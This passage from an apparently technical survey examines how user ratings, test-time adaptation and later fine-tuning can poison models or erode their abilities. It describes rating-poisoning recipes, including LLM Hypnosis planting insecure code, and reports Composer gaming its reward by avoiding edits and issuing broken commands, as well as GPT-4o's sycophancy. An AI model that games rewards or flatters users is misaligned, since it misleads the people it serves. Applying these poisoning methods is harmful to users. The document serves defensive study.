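A made-up example shows how an attacker could exploit this rule. Suppose honest users accept 30% of the suggestions for a rare programming language, and a share $a$ of the reactions to those suggestions comes from the attacker's accounts, which reject everything. The acceptance rate is then $0.3(1-a)$, which falls below 25% once $a$ exceeds about 17%. If the language accounts for 1% of all reactions, the attacker needs less than 0.2% of the total. Suggestions that honest users accept 60% of the time are much safer, because the attacker would need about 58% of the reactions to them.

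Recovery could be slow, because users can't accept suggestions that the model no longer shows. A test that forces the model to write code in the language might not reveal the problem, since the model may still be able to write it. Cursor's reward is more complicated, and no experiment has tested this attack on it.

Composer started to lose a useful behaviour without any attacker. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write earned no penalty. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In another case, the developers discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

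Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people who are trying to get work done will object. This argument depends on users wanting the product to work, but an attacker's accounts would consistently reward the bad behaviour.

Frequent updates also make gradual losses easy to miss. A model updated every five hours gets 33 updates a week. If each one lowered accuracy on some old ability by 0.2 points, no single comparison with the previous version would look alarming, but the model would lose 6.6 points in a week. The developer therefore also needs to compare each version with a reference version that stays fixed for months.

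### Attacks on models that adapt to each input

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) is the clearest demonstration that a user's inputs can erase an ability. The target was an image classifier that used test-time training, an early form of test-time adaptation. Its shared layers were used both to name the object in a picture and to recognize how far the picture had been rotated. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the system can rotate each incoming picture itself and train on the angles it used.

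Training on the rotation task harms object recognition when the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is negative, as with old and new tasks in continual learning. Perry looked for pictures that make the inner product negative, and found that rotating ordinary pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees was enough. The system assumes that an incoming picture is upright, so when the picture is already rotated, it trains on wrong answers to the rotation task.

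The attacker needed pictures from the original training set and had to know the second task, but didn't need the model's weights. A few dozen rotated pictures did serious damage, and about 1,000 cut accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set from 90.2% to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Pictures made of random pixels had no effect. Noisy photographs, and photographs altered by a standard evasion attack, caused slower and less severe forgetting.

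Perry tested the model on normal pictures with adaptation switched off, so this was forgetting in the ordinary sense. But no honest user sent pictures between the attacker's rotated ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether normal use would have repaired the damage. In preliminary tests, the attack slowed but did not stop when the model skipped updates on inputs it already handled confidently.

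Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, found that four adaptation methods were generally vulnerable to poison made with surrogate models. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that this setup let the attacker insert all the poison before adaptation began, and that another earlier one let the attacker see the current weights and other users' inputs.

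Su and colleagues gave their attacker only the model's original weights and its answers to the attacker's inputs. The attacker used those answers to keep a surrogate model close to the real one as it changed, and the poisoned inputs arrived mixed with other users' inputs. The table gives the error rate for honest users, in percent, on CIFAR-10 photographs degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. One attack pushes the model toward a specific wrong class, and the other spreads the model's confidence over all the wrong classes.

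| Adaptation method | No attack | One wrong class | All wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| TTAC | 17.4 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 17.0 |
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

The risk depends heavily on the method. Attacks more than tripled the error rates of TENT and RPL, which train on every input. The same attacks added less than 3 points to the error rates of CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time. Su and colleagues also recommend ignoring uncertain predictions, training on several altered copies of each input, and randomly restoring some of the original weights, which amounts to a small continuous rollback.

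The last row shows when an owner would do better to switch adaptation off. Under the stronger attack, TENT did far worse than a model that never adapts, while TTAC still did better than that model. On degraded photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, the model without adaptation got 82% wrong, and every adapting method did better, even under attack.

Su and colleagues also provide some evidence on how much an outdated copy of the weights helps an attacker, which the BrainWash experiments left open. The average error of TENT, EATA and SAR was 18.9% without an attack. When the attack aimed at one wrong class, the error rose to 27.7% if the attacker used only the original weights, 42.0% with the updated surrogate and 45.5% with the model's current weights. Keeping the current weights secret therefore gave little protection once the attacker could observe the model's answers.

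These tests measure harm to people using the system at the time. They don't re-evaluate the model on its original, undegraded images, so they don't show how much of its earlier ability it lost.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more selective attack, which makes a model misclassify only inputs with a trigger, such as a patch on an object that a camera records. The attacker knew the model's original weights but not the adaptation method, and submitted altered inputs in the same batch as the victim's. The attack succeeded on about 90% of inputs with the trigger, while the mix of predictions on other inputs stayed close to normal. An owner who watched only for an unusual number of any one prediction would probably miss it.

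It isn't clear that the model learned anything lasting. Many adaptation methods adjust the model's internal signals for each image using averages over the batch, so one user's inputs can change another user's answer even if the weights stay the same. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their alterations to exploit this link. If the link accounts for most of the effect, processing each user's inputs separately would be a better defence than protecting old knowledge.

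In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a central server merges the changes. In *OBLIVION*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used compromised devices to alter the weights with the highest EWC importance scores for earlier learning, which strengthened existing attacks by up to 39.2%.

In tests of devices that adapt to their users and share the results, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) found that merging updates more often increased the damage from poisoned ones.

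### Changing a language model through ratings

A user can't directly write a chatbot's training examples, because the model produces the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voting for the false one. The random choice matters because a vote can reinforce only an answer that the model gives, and has little effect if the model already gives that answer every time.

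The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The training method, KTO, raises the probability of upvoted answers and lowers that of downvoted ones. The experiments then tested the model without the attacker's instructions, by offering it a true and a false answer and by asking open-ended questions.

| Planted content | False answer chosen from two | False content in open-ended answers |
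|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | rose from 5% to 65% | no effect |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | no effect |
| Insecure program code | rose to 53% | 60% |

A model guessing between two answers would choose the false one 50% of the time, so some of these results mean less than they seem to. For example, a simpler version of the attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer about the invented animal from 5% to 51%. The model no longer reliably rejected the false answer, but it hadn't clearly adopted it either. It still gave its original answer when asked an open question about the animal.

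In those two domains, open-ended answers showed no effect even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false content. Few attackers could supply half the ratings that a popular product receives.

The result for code is more worrying. After only 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the open-ended solutions contained the planted pattern, which turned off a security check when a program connected to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact. If so, attackers can more easily use ratings to change a model's defaults, such as whether it writes secure code, than to erase its knowledge.

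Diluting malicious ratings with honest ones gave less protection than one might expect. In the choice test on financial news, 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. A large product could therefore be as exposed as a small one, but their tests stop at one malicious example per hundred ordinary ones, and a popular chatbot may collect millions of ratings.

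The training method also seems to matter. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was 11% in the choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. This is much weaker than the KTO results, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

The model's general abilities barely changed. After the attack with the invented animal, it scored about 60% on a shortened test of general knowledge, compared with 63% before. A developer who relied on such a test would therefore release the poisoned model. The researchers tested the model straight after training, so the experiments don't show whether the changes would survive later updates. They also point out that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

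### Feedback that weakened GPT-4o without an attacker

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added users' votes as a reward and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

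A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes make up 25% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.725 to 0.6. If a second change with the same effect raises the weight on pleasing users to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

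OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It now intends to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look fine.

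The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so OpenAI needed a quick temporary measure even though it still had the old model.

This case shows that feedback can remove a desirable behaviour and still satisfy users, but it may not be catastrophic forgetting. OpenAI says it starts training from a pretrained model, then adds human-written examples and rewards. If it followed that process for this update, the new version may never have learned the old restraint, rather than learning it and then losing it. In either case, only a test of the old behaviour would reveal that it was missing.

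### Later training erodes safety behaviour

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material can undo this. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as continual learning with safety as the first task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on mathematics problems, film reviews or program code. In the poisoned version, 10% of the later data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the final model answered.

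| Method | Maths, clean | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, clean | Reviews, poisoned | Code, clean | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | not tested | 1.6 | not tested | 8.7 | not tested |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

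After plain training on harmless mathematics problems alone, the model answered two thirds of the harmful requests. EWC's penalty prevented less than a third of the damage, and when the new task was code, it more than halved the model's score on that task. Dark experience replay (DER) did best. It stores 250 to 500 safety examples with the safe model's raw output scores, and penalizes changes in those scores.

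Learning without forgetting (LwF) looks nearly as good at 10% poison, but its figures there are identical to those without poison on all three tasks, which suggests a copying mistake. On mathematics with 20% poison, its rate of harmful answers jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. This fits LwF's reliance on the new data to preserve old behaviour.

Replay looks worse over a longer sequence of tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two language models on program code, summaries of German texts and science questions, in all six possible orders. None of the data was malicious. On average, Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama-3-8B's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Both models ended less safe in every order, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The highest rates came when the science questions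 were last.

The next comparison was between two ways to use 500 stored examples, about 70% of them harmful requests and the rest harmless ones that sound harmful. The model could train on written answers to these requests or match the original model's output scores, as DER does. The table gives averages over three orders, in percent.

| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Llama, harmless requests refused |
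|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three tasks | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Original output scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER probably looks much worse on Mistral here than in the earlier experiments because the starting models differed. Alssum and colleagues gave their models extra safety training first, so DER preserved safe behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started from a Mistral model that already answered half of the harmful requests, and DER preserved that behaviour too, because a method that prevents forgetting can't make the original model safer.

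Training on written answers made Mistral safer, but the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult test. Its scores on the three new tasks hardly changed, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the problem. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding more safety examples doesn't always improve safety and can make a model refuse harmless questions.

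Users might prefer a model that has lost its safety training. Llama refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in the difficult test before plain training and 11.1% after. Someone who asked only harmless questions would find the trained model more helpful, and their ratings would give the developer a reason to keep it.

### Memory outside the weights

Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. A false note can cause wrong answers, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the note removes its direct effect. A false association learned in the weights can affect every user, and the owner can't remove it just by deleting the training example that caused it.

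The developer can tell the two apart by repeating the question with the notes switched off. If the wrong answer disappears, the cause is probably in the notes. A test without notes can also miss problems that real users see. OpenAI found that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The separation no longer holds if the developer trains on conversations that the notes have influenced. A false note can then lead to a bad answer, a user can rate that answer highly, and the next update can teach it to the model. Deleting the note afterwards won't undo the training.

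None of these studies documents an attack that made a deployed system forget. The successful attacks ran on research copies, and the changes in Composer and GPT-4o happened without an attacker. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a small loss caused by malicious ratings would look much like an ordinary fault in an update. A developer might fix it without ever finding out who caused it.

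### A worked assessment of one assistant

Suppose a software company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about current and older versions of the company's products and writes short programs. The company built the assistant on an openly released language model with 8 billion parameters. It trains the model every week on about 40,000 customer ratings and every three months on resolved support conversations. It also keeps notes on each customer outside the model's weights.

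| Entry point | Who can use it | Main danger | First precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | any customer account | insecure code or a preferred wrong answer | limit the votes that count from each account |
| Support conversations | customers and staff | wrong facts, lost refusals | have staff check a sample, and replay safety examples |
| Customer notes | the customer, and anyone whose documents the assistant reads | wrong answers for that customer | keep conversations that relied on notes out of training |
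| Original model | its publisher | a backdoor that later training preserves | download it from a publisher the company trusts |

The 200 malicious ratings that changed Zephyr's code would make up 0.5% of one week's ratings, a smaller share than any that Hillel and colleagues report as successful, but the company can't assume that a share this small is safe. If it counts at most five ratings a week from each account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 200 in one week. The company could also ignore ratings of answers whose wording came from the customer's own prompt. This would block the published attack, though a more careful attacker might find another way to elicit the answer.

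A patient attacker could spread the votes over many weeks. If the same accounts push in the same direction in every update, the attack is frequent in Hu and Duan's sense, so the company can't count on a penalty alone to make the error fade.

Before each release, the company should retest five old abilities on questions that it never uses for training:

- answering questions about older product versions, which few customers now ask about and so few honest ratings protect
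- writing code with the usual security checks
- refusing harmful requests
- answering harmless requests that sound harmful
- correcting a customer who is wrong

The questions should be open-ended, since Zephyr's forced-choice answers differed so much from what it wrote freely. The company should also run some of them with typical customer notes switched on.

With 400 questions for each ability and a normal score of 90%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.1 points if the errors are independent. If the company blocked any release that fell more than 5 points below a fixed reference version on any ability, it would block about one release in 20 by chance alone, or two or three a year. This rule would catch a true loss of 10 points about 98% of the time, but a true loss of 5 points only about half the time. Because the reference stays fixed, a slow decline has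 more chances to trigger a block as it grows. Staff should also be able to block a release that passes every test but seems wrong to them, a power OpenAI's testers lacked.

Keeping old versions for rollback takes little storage if the company trains small added sets of parameters, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a set like theirs has about 14 million parameters and takes up about 55 megabytes, so a year of weekly copies needs less than 3 gigabytes. The company must also set aside the ratings it has collected since the first bad version, because they may include the attacker's votes and they apply to answers from a model it has withdrawn. While the company restores the old version, it can change the assistant's standing instructions or stop the assistant from writing code.

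The assistant's most likely loss is weaker refusals, which training on support conversations may cause without any attacker, as harmless data did in every sequence that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried. The company should therefore replay safety examples and measure both kinds of refusal before it addresses more elaborate threats. The next most likely problem is malicious ratings that make insecure code the default, because the attacker needs only customer accounts and the published attack worked with a few hundred votes. An attack that makes the assistant forget one older product version is possible in principle, but nobody has demonstrated one on a language model through ratings or ordinary-looking text. A backdoor in the original model could do more harm than any of these, and the five tests would probably miss it.
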